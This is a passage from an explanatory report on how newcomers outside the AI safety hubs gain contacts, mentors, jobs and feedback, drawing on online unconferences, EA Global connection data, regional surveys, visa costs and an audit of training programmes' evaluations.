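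Online, newcomers depend heavily on their mentor or lead for introductions. One SPAR mentee described a mentor who was "extremely willing to share his connections", but someone with a less generous mentor has few other ways to meet people. Team-mates can matter just as much. Lucius Bushnaq joined the sixth camp, which was entirely online, and worked on the resulting project for another two years, first on grants and then at Apollo Research. According to Ellen, two of Apollo's founders and four of its other staff are alumni of the camp. Bushnaq thinks that without the camp he would probably have needed at least another year to get a job in AI safety, and might never have got one.

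## What do people get from conferences and workshops attended online?

At a conference, newcomers can meet dozens of people in a few days instead of relying on one mentor for introductions. Since 2020, many have been able to attend online. Online attendees learn a lot, but they tend to make fewer new contacts than people who go in person.

### How an online unconference runs

Linsefors ran Web-TAISU, a four-day online unconference, in May 2020. She prepared some ideas of her own beforehand in case too few people offered sessions. The event ran on QiqoChat, a website where people can move between video rooms. On the second day, Linsefors wrote in the comments on *I am excited to announce Web-TAISU!* (2020) that she had underestimated the need for reminders and that people could still join. Another commenter had just started a new job and would have missed a gathering in Blackpool even without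 the pandemic, but planned to attend part of this one.

Some sessions showed outsiders unfinished research. Joe Collman, who had been collaborating with OpenAI, spoke about AI safety via debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges the result. His topic included the method's unresolved issues, according to *Discussion Days*, a list of talks from this and later events. One participant left with a better sense of the gaps in their knowledge. Another got feedback on their blog posts and an offer of comments on future drafts, according to AI Safety Support.

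A follow-up event that summer put more effort into matching people. *Web AI discussion groups* describes how participants proposed topics on Reddit and voted for the ones they wanted to discuss. The organiser then put the topics in a shared document, where people marked their interests and the hours they were busy.

According to Horizon Omega's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective*, an algorithm scheduled 40 sessions over four days at the Virtual AI Safety Unconference (VAISU) in May 2024 to suit participants' preferences and availability. Participants could talk on a Discord server, and a separate system recommended people for them to meet. They also voted on which ten sessions should win a prize.

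AI Safety Camp's organisers chose a much simpler format for the Minimal AI Safety Unconference (MAISU) in April 2026. Anyone could add a session to the schedule, pick a time and set up a video call, or use the camp's Zoom account if no one else was using it. Sessions could overlap, and people talked between sessions on the AI Alignment Slack. The event was free and open to people with no expertise. Teams from that year's camp also gave short talks, so a newcomer could hear about a range of projects in one weekend.

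Two people can organise an event like this, whereas VAISU's 2023 edition had two staff and 14 volunteers. But participants have to work out for themselves whom to meet, which is hard for people new to the field.

### From 400 registrations to 19 answers

VAISU is a good case for judging how much people get from an online unconference, because Horizon Omega published figures for each stage. In 2024, 400 people registered, about 145 of them joined the Discord server, and between 60 and 100 took part in sessions. Only 19 answered the survey afterwards.

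The early dropouts are not very worrying, since registering takes little effort. A bigger concern is that the results come from 19 people, between a fifth and a third of those who took part.

These 19 attended an average of 4.5 sessions each. If all participants had attended that many, each session would have had about 7 to 11 people, which is a good size for a discussion. The average across all participants was probably lower, since people who answer surveys tend to be keener.

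Respondents also compared the event with what they would otherwise have done. Going by the reported percentages, 12 of the 19 considered it somewhat of a net positive, four found it significantly more valuable, two called it a game changer for their career or otherwise, and one called it a waste of time.

The 19 respondents made an average of 1.8 new contacts they expected to stay in touch with. From this, Horizon Omega estimated that the event had produced 30 to 100 such contacts. The actual number depends on how closely the other participants resembled the respondents.

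| Assumption | New contacts |
|---|---|
| Only the 19 respondents made any | about 34 |
| 60 people took part, and the other 41 made half as many each | about 71 |
| 60 people took part, and all made 1.8 | 108 |
| 100 people took part, and all made 1.8 | 180 |

Horizon Omega's range roughly spans the first row to the third. The second row is probably more accurate than the third, because people who made no contacts had less reason to fill in the form. Even 34 could be too high, because if two respondents met and each reported the other, the total counts that contact twice.

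Better organisation might have raised these numbers. Horizon Omega said its matching system was weak because the registration form hadn't asked for enough information and the team hadn't given the system enough time. It also wanted to invite more senior researchers. A newcomer who meets two other newcomers has made two contacts, but they may not know about unpublished results or job openings.

### Connections at EA Global

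The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has much more data. It runs EA Global, a series of conferences for people in effective altruism, many of whom work on AI safety or want to. It measures success mainly by counting connections, defined as people the respondent met at the event and would now feel comfortable asking for a favour. This is probably a higher bar than expecting to stay in touch.

CEA held its October 2021 conference both in London and online. The roughly 900 people who attended in person made an average of 10.24 connections each, while the 630 who attended online averaged 2.41. In-person attendees were also more willing to recommend the event, at 9.1 out of 10 compared with 8.1 for online attendees.

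Missing survey answers probably make the gap look smaller than it is. That year 74% of in-person attendees filled in the survey, but only 39% of virtual attendees did. CEA suspects that those who engage most with an event are more likely both to make connections and to fill in the survey. In the extreme case where people who didn't fill it in made no connections, the averages would fall to about 7.6 in London and 0.9 online.

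However, this was a poor test of what an online conference can do. The organisers concentrated on London and admitted that they hadn't optimised the virtual side. One of them later said that attendees and speakers at hybrid events who might like to meet people online are often too busy with the in-person conference. The online group may also have included more first-time attendees, which would lower its average, because newcomers made fewer connections than returning attendees at CEA's earlier events.

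Separate virtual conferences seem to lead to more connections than virtual attendance at an in-person conference. In 2023 a CEA organiser, replying to comments on *How much do EAGs cost and why*, estimated that virtual conferences produce around half as many connections per person as in-person ones. The virtual attendees in 2021 made less than a quarter as many as people in London.

Virtual events also look worse when judged by total connections than by some of CEA's other measures. Someone looking for a mentor may need only one good conversation, and CEA found little difference overall between virtual and in-person events in whether people made at least one important connection. However, fewer people did so at EAGxVirtual in 2020 than at the London conference the year before.

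EAGxVirtual was much more successful at changing attendees' minds, particularly those of first-time attendees. This may have had more to do with the audience than with the format, since newcomers have more to learn, and CEA got a lot of positive feedback from people who could not normally attend in person. Still, reaching those people is one of the main reasons to hold a conference online.

### Should conferences move online?

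One critic argued that CEA should move almost all its conferences online. Most attendees fly home afterwards, so the friendships they make have to continue online anyway. To keep in touch, they must switch to a channel they have never used together, and that small effort can be enough to end a new friendship. If they first met in a virtual space that stayed open, they could keep running into each other there.

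The critic also thought that counting connections was misguided, because most of the value comes from a few close relationships. The critic's closest friend had been more than a thousand times as useful to their work as their median connection. Crowded conferences may also attract people who already have plenty of friends. As an alternative, the critic pointed to a scheme that matched about 33 people for online conversations. Of the 17 who answered a survey, about half had no local community and five said they had made a friend.

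The critic helped run a virtual workspace in Gather Town and found it hard to keep people coming back. The workspace hosted an unconference for about 60 people, and the team expected some of them to return and work there, but only one or two came back to look.

A member of CEA's events team replied that virtual events lead to fewer connections and get lower ratings, and that many people find them draining. The organiser also thought that people who make more connections probably make more close friends. In response to the claim that conference friendships continue online anyway, the organiser said that many people move to hubs because they value being near one another. But the organiser strongly supported virtual conferences, since many people can't afford to attend in person, and saw no need to cancel one kind to have the other. The critic then said they had framed their argument badly and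 were not trying to reduce in-person activity.

CEA had good reason to keep both, but neither side knew how many connections lasted. Another commenter had suggested asking a random sample of attendees to follow up on the connections they reported and seeing who responded. CEA said it already planned to do this. In 2023 it still mostly tracked connections, attendance and ratings, though the organiser said the aim was changes in career plans, weighted by their impact, per dollar spent.

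The same organiser said that if CEA cared only about connections per dollar, it might run only virtual conferences. Each EA Global ticket cost CEA about $1,500 at the time, of which attendees paid around $200. But the organiser's intuition was that people were much less likely to make a big career change, such as leaving a doctorate, after a virtual event. If that is right, connections made online may be a poor substitute for those made in person.

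### Who could come when science went online

Three scientific conferences that moved online in 2020 show that travel costs had been keeping many people away. They were ICLR, a machine learning conference, and meetings of the American Astronomical Society and the North American Membrane Society. Researchers found that audiences were about 40 to 120% larger than in earlier years, and that the number of women attending rose by 60 to 260%.

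Attending in person had cost scientists from Africa an average of 80 to 250% of their country's annual economic output per person, compared with about 3% for Americans. Even students at the membrane conference, many of them from richer countries, had paid an average of $1,612. These were academic scientists during a pandemic, so the increases may not carry over exactly to AI safety, but researchers outside the hubs face the same fares.

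Time zones are still a problem for online events. The membrane conference held live talks that fell around or after midnight in Asia, and attendance from Asia dropped by 62% while attendance from Europe doubled. ICLR released most of its talks as recordings, and attendance from every region rose. An unconference can't solve the problem with recordings, because participants come mainly to talk to one another.

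Meeting people was the weakest part of these conferences too. In surveys, 96% of respondents at the membrane conference and 75% at an online photonics meeting preferred to network in person, and many found the online attempts contrived. The software of early 2020 was probably part of the reason. A later conference on water research used Gather Town, and all 56 people who answered its survey wanted to have it again. Another photonics meeting, in January 2020, encouraged people to watch together at local sites, and about half of them did. Local sites could also suit AI safety researchers in cities too small to hold their own conference.

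Organisers can also decide who talks to whom. Zajdela (2021) argues in *Catalyzing collaborations* that the conversations organisers assign at a conference help determine which scientists form teams. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (2026) examines four conferences with fewer than 70 participants each. Of nearly 114,000 possible groups of three, only 52 went on to collaborate, and the members of those groups had interacted more during the conference than members of other groups. All four conferences took place in person, but an online organiser can put people in small groups just as easily.

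### Mentors for newcomers

At EA Connect, its free virtual conference in December 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) let newcomers book meetings only with mentors. People whom CEA had accepted to an earlier conference could also book meetings with one another. According to the event's website, past conferences had shown that newcomers got more from structured mentoring than from networking with one another. EA Connect was open to everyone, and registrations passed 3,000 two weeks beforehand.

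According to CEA's *EA Connect 2025* (2025), the organisers expected more than 1,500 newcomers and had recruited about 120 mentors, or at least 12 newcomers per mentor. Meetings lasted 15 minutes, so meeting every newcomer would have taken each mentor more than three hours. The organisers warned that some people would miss out. Newcomers could still send anyone a message, join group meetups or ask speakers questions during office hours.

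Many who registered probably didn't attend. CEA counted 2,630 different people across all its virtual events in 2025, fewer than had registered for this event alone. The 2025 count was more than double the 1,230 people it counted in 2024.

Ondřej Kubů, a mathematical physicist in Madrid with a strong interest in the risks of advanced AI, describes in *EA Connect 2025* learning mostly from the online event's talks and speakers' office hours. Kubů asked a speaker, Joey Savoie, how to judge donations to AI governance, and Savoie admitted that he gave little to it because the results were so hard to assess. That made Kubů consider giving some money to pandemic preparedness instead. During the event Kubů also pledged to give away 10% of their income. Kubů doesn't mention making any new contacts, but wasn't planning to change careers and may not have been looking for them.

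### Two days in London

Kyungeun Lim's *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) describes a very different experience at an event run by FAR.AI in March 2026. Lim had moved into AI safety from physics and industry through a fellowship in Cambridge. Lim's project was about unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. A model that stops giving dangerous answers may still contain the knowledge, so Lim was looking for a way to check inside the model.

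Lim had three or four scheduled meetings a day and many more conversations over coffee and meals. A question that came up in many of them was why most researchers study a model's activations, which change with every input, rather than its weights, which stay the same. Some people defended studying activations, and others asked what exactly Lim wanted to find out. Lim found being asked this more useful than a direct answer, because it meant working out what the measurement was for before choosing a method.

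Two people separately told Lim to talk to the same researcher, whose work overlapped closely with the project. The researcher had thought about the problem for longer, explained the limitations of both approaches and gave feedback as if he were reviewing a paper. During a coffee break, Lim also met a researcher who shared a paper she was working on and suggested they might collaborate after the fellowship.

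Little of this strictly required meeting in person. The expert could have given the same feedback on a video call, and someone at Web-TAISU was also offered comments on drafts. But Lim first had to learn that the expert existed, and did so because two people who heard about the project thought of him. Someone who meets one or two people at an online event has fewer chances of getting such a referral. The coffee-break conversation would have been even harder to arrange online, since neither person was looking for the other.

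Lim's experience also depended a lot on how attendees were selected. Applicants had to describe their work, what they hoped to learn and whom they wanted to meet. FAR.AI invited only about 15% of the fellows in Lim's programme who applied, and the programme accepts fewer than 1% of applicants. Lim thought this selectivity made people more willing to trust a newcomer. An online event with the same guest list might have gone nearly as well, and an in-person event open to everyone might have gone worse. Lim also wrote the account within weeks, too soon to know whether the collaboration would happen.

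### Can people attend the selective workshops from home?

FAR.AI doesn't advertise any way to attend remotely on its event page, *London Alignment Workshop*, or in its later report, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). More than 200 people attended. Conversations, including messages on the event's app, were off the record by default, though speakers could put their talks on the record. People who weren't there could later watch a recording of Neel Nanda's talk on interpretability, but they couldn't ask him about it at the workshop.

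Outsiders find it difficult even to apply. FAR.AI's events are invite-only, and its *Events Expression of Interest Form* tells people not to expect a reply. Someone who hears nothing can't tell whether their work was too weak or didn't suit the event.

Other organisers of selective events also expect people to travel. The *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*, held near Boston in September 2026, accepted applications but did not advertise a remote option. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) offered some help with travel costs for the institute's invite-only conference in London in October 2025. The institute particularly wanted mathematicians and computer scientists who had never worked on AI safety. Travel money doesn't help people who can't get a visa or leave their children.

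There may be practical reasons for keeping these events in person. People may speak less freely about unfinished work if someone could be recording the call. A hybrid workshop might also repeat the problems of CEA's 2021 conference, with online attendees waiting for in-person attendees to find time for them.

One commenter on EA Global's costs suggested that CEA could offer a cheaper option, a ticket for access only to Swapcard, the app attendees use to find one another and book meetings. Ticket holders would miss the talks and coffee breaks but could arrange video calls at a time when everyone was expecting to meet new people. FAR.AI used the same app in London, and Lim was getting invitations on it before the workshop began. A researcher at home could have had some of those meetings, especially if FAR.AI had set aside a day for calls before everyone travelled.

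## What do remote participants say they are still left out of?

Besides missing conferences, people far from the hubs have trouble finding jobs, mentors, feedback and companionship. One organiser in Australia and New Zealand has tried to measure which of these problems are worst.

### Thirty-seven answers from Australia and New Zealand

The organiser interviewed 35 local people for about an hour each and grouped the difficulties they described into 15 barriers. In a survey, people then rated how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 for "not at all" to 5 for "extremely". A 2 meant "somewhat" and a 3 meant "moderately". Of the 37 people who answered, 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. These are seven of the 15 barriers:

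| Barrier | Everyone (37) | Technical (21) | Governance (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few local, well-paid jobs | 3.11 | 2.81 | 3.46 |
| Lack of mentorship | 3.03 | 3.30 | 2.62 |
| Not knowing how much more to learn | 2.72 | 2.55 | 3.08 |
| Weak local networks | 2.33 | 2.15 | 2.54 |
| Lack of good feedback | 2.08 | 2.50 | 1.23 |
| Trouble keeping up with openings | 1.97 | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| Trouble getting career advice | 1.75 | 1.65 | 1.77 |

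Respondents had the least trouble with things that a website, a newsletter or a single call can provide, such as career advice and news of openings. This suggests that online services already provide these fairly well. More surprisingly, technical people rated the lack of a mentor as their biggest barrier, even though mentors can work by video call. The most likely explanation is that there are too few mentors everywhere, and programmes like MATS also turn away most applicants who live nearby.

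Of the 36 people who answered a question about loneliness, 24 had sometimes or often felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing a career in AI safety, and two had always felt that way. The two thirds that the organiser reported doesn't include those two. Thirty of the 36 had felt self-doubt, fear of failure or similar emotions at least sometimes.

The survey can't show how much of this comes from living far away, because nobody asked people in London or Berkeley the same questions. More than half of the respondents were still hoping to get into the field, and people looking for work have reasons to doubt themselves wherever they live. People who feel stuck may also be more likely to fill in a survey about barriers. The organiser, who is not a trained social scientist, set aside only a few hours to write up the results and warned readers to expect errors. With 37 responses, the gap between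 jobs and mentorship is too small to mean anything, but the gap between technical and governance people on feedback is probably real.

One person who replied to the results had spent about three years in places with little or no local effective altruism community. They found online contact much worse than meeting in person but "a heck of a lot better than nothing", and regular contact with the same people had made them less lonely. In another reply, someone recommended a video chat about once a month with a few regulars, which had given them more of a sense of community than reading forums and Slack. Such a chat takes almost no effort to organise. Cohort courses also create small groups, but they usually end after a few weeks, just as people have got to know each other.

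### Bangalore, Russian-language media and Latin America

A newcomer in Bangalore with a background in business software finished a career bootcamp run by CEA in June 2026, about three months after first getting involved. The bootcamp showed them organisations and opportunities that they would otherwise have taken much longer to find, but afterwards they struggled to keep up the momentum. They compared the field to a fashionable part of town full of cafés, most of which people elsewhere can only talk about online. They could not work out where the operations jobs were, and suspected that people were sharing many opportunities in closed conversations. Several others on the bootcamp had the same impression. Their difficulty finding the jobs straight after the bootcamp shows a real gap in the programme, although they had been involved for only a short time and asked readers to correct any mistakes.

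The second account comes from an editor who spent fifteen years in Russian-language media and now lives in the United States. The editor found plenty of introductory material online, but had much more trouble finding people who would give feedback, invite a stranger to a Slack channel or explain which organisations were credible. Remote tickets to big events didn't help much, because they gave access to the talks but not to the conversations between them. People who attend in person also tend to find the conversations most valuable. The Curve, a 2025 AI conference with about 350 attendees, put its recorded talks online. But when the organisers asked Helen Toner of Georgetown University for her impressions, she described talking to people around a firepit, according to Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*.

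The editor argues that the barriers reinforce one another. Employers may not recognise a career in another country, so a newcomer has to produce work that proves their ability. Someone with a job and a family has little time for this, and without contacts in the field they don't know which work would impress anyone. A grant or a course removes only one of these obstacles. The editor made up for unrecognised credentials by publishing small tools for testing AI systems, but thinks individuals can do much less about their lack of contacts. This is one person's experience, though the editor has now seen the field from both sides.

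The account from Latin America is more a survey of the region's groups than a list of complaints. Its author, a Brazilian who used to manage a research programme at Oxford, found that the region's two best-known training programmes, in Brazil and Mexico, had closed. The largest group is now in Buenos Aires and has a couple of hundred members. It runs in-person courses with BlueDot and weekly workshops where people rebuild recent papers in code. Members have published research on overseeing AI systems, some of it with established researchers abroad.

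These people have a curriculum, each other and some outside collaborators, but they lack a permanent laboratory with salaries, senior staff and computing power. Much of their research comes out of short hackathons, and the author thinks it can't grow into a longer programme without an institution behind it. No online format can fix that without money. Many people also leave for jobs in the hubs, which makes it harder to build anything at home.

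Isolation can also deprive the hubs of knowledge. Researchers in Brazil built a test called MiJaBench in English and Portuguese and found that whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend heavily on which minority group the request targets. Someone in Berkeley could run the test but would have trouble writing it without knowing Portuguese and Brazil.

### Private drafts and members-only forums

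Researchers often share unfinished work by sending a Google Doc to people they trust, who may pass it on. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* describes these informal networks as hard to expand safely. Its author knew of no better system for work that should stay private, and neither did the people they asked. Outsiders miss these drafts mainly because nobody with a copy thinks to send them one, and they can't ask for a document they have never heard of.

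Keeping drafts private can also hurt the people who write them. One outsider who saw a sample of private discussions about AI governance was worried to find that the writers assumed developers could make advanced AI both safe and competitive at a reasonable cost. Technical researchers were often much less optimistic, and thought safety would require a different kind of global coordination. More of them might have objected if they had seen the drafts.

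The difficulty in sharing unpublished safety work with remote participants is deciding whom to trust. Better software would not solve this, because sending a document to Bangalore is already as easy as sending it across the office. One proposal is to let outside researchers see a laboratory's unpublished work if they sign a confidentiality agreement and accept limits on what they publish. This could help someone with a track record, but a laboratory would have little reason to offer such access to a beginner.

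People who work near a laboratory may also lack internal access. *Safety Fellowship*, a listing for OpenAI's programme from September 2026 to February 2027, offers fellows mentorship, a stipend and computing power, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems, whether they work remotely or from a workspace in Berkeley.

People can be left out of online discussion too. Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only members can post or comment directly. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify, according to Transformer. Applicants need to earn significant trust from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student in interpretability describes applying twice in 2020 and hearing nothing. The student got an answer only because a co-author, Owen, was already a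 member and knew a moderator. The moderator suggested publishing their post on LessWrong first, but the co-authors posted it from Owen's account instead, so the student couldn't reply to comments on their own work. A clear standard and a prompt reply would have fixed this without anyone having to travel.

### Jobs that people hear about from friends

Information about careers also circulates privately. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* began when someone joined a fellowship in January 2026 and expected to find plenty of published material on the skills the field needed. Most of what people knew was unwritten or in unpublished documents, and they passed it on when they bumped into each other at EA Global. The fellow analysed three years of adverts from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, and found that leading AI companies asked for information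 security skills in 49% of their adverts. Training programmes rarely emphasise these skills. Anyone can now read the findings, and the fellow needed only the job board's data and some time to produce them, so private knowledge of this kind is fairly easy to replace.

Job adverts don't cover the roles that employers fill privately. One person who helps newcomers into the field guesses that 30 to 50% of paid roles never go through an open application round. Someone who replied guessed more than 80% for senior jobs and about 20% for junior ones. Nobody has counted, but the two guesses are compatible, and the second implies that experienced people changing careers are the most affected.

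Employers have an understandable reason to rely on referrals from colleagues, since applications can be numerous and hard to judge. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on 25 interviews in 2026 with career changers and people who hire, mentions one job that attracted 670 applications. One interviewee said a CV might get 30 seconds of attention. Some applicants had used AI to tailor their CVs so closely to the job that they couldn't discuss the experience they listed.

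A better job board could lead employers to rely even more on friends' recommendations, because more people would hear about each opening and apply. Outsiders would probably gain more from short, paid projects that let someone in the field see what they can do. SPAR and AI Safety Camp already offer people a chance to show their abilities through projects, if they can afford to work unpaid or part-time.

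Some opportunities don't reach people even though they are public. In 2022 an organiser who had recently moved to Berkeley had about 101 one-to-one conversations at conferences in Oxford, Boston and London. *Three Reflections from 101 EA Global Conversations* describes people who had put more than 100 hours into alignment work but didn't know about ideas and people well known in Berkeley. Its made-up but typical example is a student who has never heard of a well-known research challenge, an influential series of forum posts on how AI systems might develop their own goals, or a fund that might pay for her to study.

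All three were public, so the student needed someone to tell her about them more than access to a private document. In Berkeley this happens over lunch. The organiser did it at conferences by asking who would be useful for each person to talk to and adding them to group chats. This would work just as well after a video call. The hard part is finding people who know the field well enough and will give half an hour to a stranger.

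### Waiting for an answer

Rejected applicants often learn nothing about why they failed. Seven people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* saw this as one of the biggest things the field could improve. Without an explanation, candidates can't tell whether they lack a skill, described their experience badly or applied at the wrong time. Someone in a hub can ask a friend who knows the employer, but a person applying from abroad may send the same application to the next organisation.

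Organisations can give rejected applicants feedback without writing hundreds of individual letters. At least one has tried sending common themes to everyone rejected at the same stage, which would take perhaps an hour and reach applicants anywhere. Newcomers would still need an expert's time for detailed comments on their research, and meeting on Zoom doesn't give the expert more of it. An office mainly helps by allowing very short questions. Few people would book a call to ask whether a graph looks odd, but they might ask the person at the next desk.

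### Learning how insiders talk

Newcomers also have to learn the field's language. One experienced professional applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety, and was rejected in the first round without understanding why. Shortly afterwards, they attended an EA Global conference and told an acquaintance, "Oh, I get it now."

In interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five people involved in hiring described questions meant to test candidates' values. In practice, the questions tested whether candidates had attended the right events, taken part in known programmes and picked up the vocabulary. Nine candidates didn't know which of these things mattered. An employer who asks such questions may learn whether a candidate has friends who care about the dangers of AI rather than whether the candidate cares about them.

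One hiring manager at a small AI safety group, however, wanted people who had thought seriously about the risks but didn't mind if they had never heard the phrase "takeoff speed" (how quickly AI might go from matching people to far surpassing them). Online courses can teach what this manager wanted. 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* reports that several of the 38 leaders of AI organisations surveyed in 2026 thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented person enough context for a job outside technical research. Online formats can do more about this complaint than about any of the others.

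Courses have a harder time teaching styles of reasoning. Writers on LessWrong usually spell out their assumptions and how confident they are in each claim. The Russian-speaking editor, who comes from outside this tradition, points out that people elsewhere may show authority by bringing many ideas together without hedging each one. Readers in AI safety may take this for sloppy thinking. A course can explain the convention and let people practise it, and language models can help with the English. But readers also bear some of the responsibility, and can ask how sure a writer is before assuming that the writer hasn't thought about it.

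### Time zones, visas and fares

Time zones affect the regions in these accounts differently. Early afternoon in Bangalore is morning in London, so the two can easily work together, but people in Bangalore have to stay up late to talk to Berkeley. Sydney's morning is the previous afternoon in California, while London starts work as Sydney finishes. Buenos Aires overlaps with both hubs, London and Berkeley, for several hours a day. An organiser who wants all of these people on one call has to ask someone to attend at night, as the Finnish bootcamp did for its outside speakers. For regular meetings, it makes more sense to run separate groups and match people with mentors in the hub whose working day overlaps with theirs.

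Written discussion can also help, but it is slow. A newcomer in Sydney who posts a question for colleagues in London may wait until the next day for a reply, and another day if those colleagues ask for more detail.

Visas can keep people out even when someone else pays for the trip. More than half of the African researchers invited to the 2018 Black in AI workshop in Montreal missed it because their visas came too late or not at all, Fortune (2019) reported. The workshop was part of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and was meant to include people the field had overlooked. A tourist visa costs people from sub-Saharan Africa $52 on average, or about three weeks' work for an average earner, according to *Citizenship privilege harms science*. Western Europeans pay less than $18, which may be less than an hour's work.

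Some programmes in the hubs try to make it easier for people elsewhere to take part. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* covers travel and housing in Berkeley and gives guidance on visas, but it is for people already working full-time on AI safety. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* offers London as a fallback for anyone who can't get a US visa. For its autumn round, MATS was willing to consider remote participation for exceptional candidates, case by case. This is better than a flat refusal, but someone who can't travel may have to be a stronger candidate than those who can.

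Employers can create the same problem late in hiring. Some ask candidates to do work tests in person over several days, which is difficult for anyone who needs a visa or can't easily leave a job. They could run most of these tests online, though they would learn less about how a candidate gets on with the team.

Another option is to hold programmes in places that people can reach. One attendee at a conference in Singapore met many people whom visa rules had kept out of existing programmes, and suggested running something like MATS in India. Someone else recommended the country with the most generous visa rules. Either would solve the travel problem for many people, but the programme would also have to persuade mentors to come.

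### The case for working in one place

In March 2023 a job seeker asked on LessWrong whether there were any alignment jobs outside London and the San Francisco Bay Area. A commenter on the thread, *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, counted 112 AI safety and policy roles on the 80,000 Hours job board. Of these, 61 were in San Francisco, 16 were in London, and the other 35 were remote or elsewhere in the world.

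A LessWrong developer gave the employers' side. At the developer's previous job, in a technology company, managers planned three months ahead and divided work into clear tasks. Working remotely made little difference until a couple of late projects involved more people and became hard to coordinate. The developer guessed that LessWrong's team of three could work remotely and lose only 30 to 40% of their performance if they only built features for the website. But the team spent much of its time asking what would actually help to solve alignment, and might change direction at short notice. At the time, it was partway through two weeks of alignment research. The developer thought that such work required constant conversation, and that the same was true of most alignment organisations because they were small and the field had few settled methods.

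This argument is plausible. Someone can work alone from written instructions if the task is clear, but when nobody knows what the task is, people have to explain half-formed ideas, notice confusion and start again. Waiting several hours each time would be very frustrating. The argument also fits the Finnish organisers' decision to save open-ended projects for their week together.

Still, the figure is a guess by a developer who had changed their mind after finding few suitable remote jobs. In *Do any AI alignment orgs hire remotely?*, the developer had offered to travel about a tenth of the time. CEA, which was working with LessWrong on the software behind both organisations' forums, replied that its own team was remote-first and hiring. The volunteers who developed sparse autoencoders also did fairly undefined work remotely, although they had more time than a small team facing a deadline.

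Even if the estimate is right, an employer has to compare it with what it loses by hiring only people who can move. A remote employee who loses 30 to 40% of their output would need to be about 1.4 to 1.7 times as productive as the best local candidate to make up for it, ignoring any extra work for colleagues. A gap that large is unusual in ordinary jobs, but not in jobs that need a rare skill. An Australian who replied to the developer's search had looked for remote alignment work at every change of job, but couldn't leave for family reasons and ended up in industry each time. *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?* argues that there may be many such people, because moving can mean losing nearly all of one's friends and contacts.

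The developer's argument is also about colleagues who work on the same problem all day. It supports employers putting a team in one office, but it doesn't justify leaving a stranger's application unanswered or withholding a draft that could safely be shared. A newcomer needs far less conversation to understand a team's debate than someone who has to help settle it.

### Left out in Berkeley

One enthusiast visited Berkeley in 2022 and wrote a guide urging others to spend a summer there. They described it as a year-round conference where a visitor could learn who disagreed with whom and hear about jobs and grants. People were also more willing to trust a newcomer they met in the right office, since someone must have let them in. The enthusiast guessed that people who stayed home and talked to those who had been there would get less than half the benefit.

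A year later, the enthusiast added a correction, saying they had been overconfident and had not realised how much their experience depended on their personality, daily activities and access to offices. Visitors who were less outgoing or had no easy way in often got much less out of the trip. The enthusiast thought that perhaps as many people disliked the Bay Area as liked it.

Another visitor went to Berkeley in February 2023 to ask people what they found difficult about the community. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people, talked more casually to about 30, and turned the experiences of about ten of them into short anonymous stories. In one, a young safety researcher avoids asking basic questions because he is afraid possible mentors and collaborators will think he is stupid and ignore him. In another, a newcomer happens to meet an established professional, who invites him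 to an after-work party at an office. He hadn't known such parties existed. Talking to several well-known alignment researchers there gives him ideas that may help his research.

The visitor was looking for problems, so the stories don't show how common those problems are. One person felt that his first week in Berkeley was like coming home, and the researcher who avoided basic questions felt less strongly about it by the time the stories came out. But the party shows that people in a hub can depend on personal invitations just as much as people abroad. The newcomer still needed luck to get invited, though he was much more likely than someone abroad to run into a person who would invite him.

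*Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?*, from December 2025, describes people who have a wonderful weekend at a rationalist event, move to Berkeley to be near their new friends, and discover that many of them live in other cities and the rest are busy. Some never become as much a part of the community as they had hoped, and a few leave with hard feelings. One resident replied that moving from New York had been an incredibly good decision, but had heard of others who took years to find a good social circle, particularly if they hadn't come for a job or programme in the field. The essay is more about friendship than research, but a newcomer who knows nobody will also hear less about research.

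People who work in person also experience loneliness and strain. A resident on a summer programme at Constellation in 2026 saw a fair amount of burnout there and met people who felt isolated. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* cites a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety and other causes, in which 68% had trouble switching off from work and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The survey is small and self-selected, and it measured something different from the one in Australia and New Zealand, but it is a reason not to blame distance for all of the unhappiness in Sydney and Melbourne.

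Living in a hub may add to the strain. Some residents at Constellation talked about AI at work, over lunch and again at home with their housemates. One arrived with many contacts and a plan to change their whole life for the field, but quickly burned out and went back towards a more conventional career. Remote workers miss many of those conversations, but find it easier to keep friends who prefer to talk about other things.

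## How strong is the evidence that remote access works?

Reports from remote participants, good or bad, rarely include a comparison. A funder judging an online programme needs to know what participants would have achieved without it, and one choosing between paying for video calls and flights also needs to know how much more they would have gained in person. AI safety programmes have published very little on either question, so most of the better evidence comes from other fields.

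### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited 17 programmes that train people for AI safety. The auditor was new to the field and had no stake in any of them. The 17 included SPAR, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot Impact, as well as MATS and other fellowships in the hubs. The auditor used AI to search for the programmes' claims, then checked every figure on the live page.

| What the programme publishes | Programmes out of 17 |
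|---|---|
| Any comparison group, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about its methods beside the main figure | 2 |

According to the auditor, all 17 programmes score their applicants, reject a large majority of them and keep their contact details, so any programme could have checked what became of the people it rejected. Donors have given such programmes at least $70 million without asking for this check.

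Only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment, the one by Arb Research, and published it in full. The camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and the auditor noticed that organisations with more money tended to share fewer details. The head of MATS replied that the camp had probably commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to. That explanation is fair, but it also means donors have been rewarding programmes that don't commission outside assessments.

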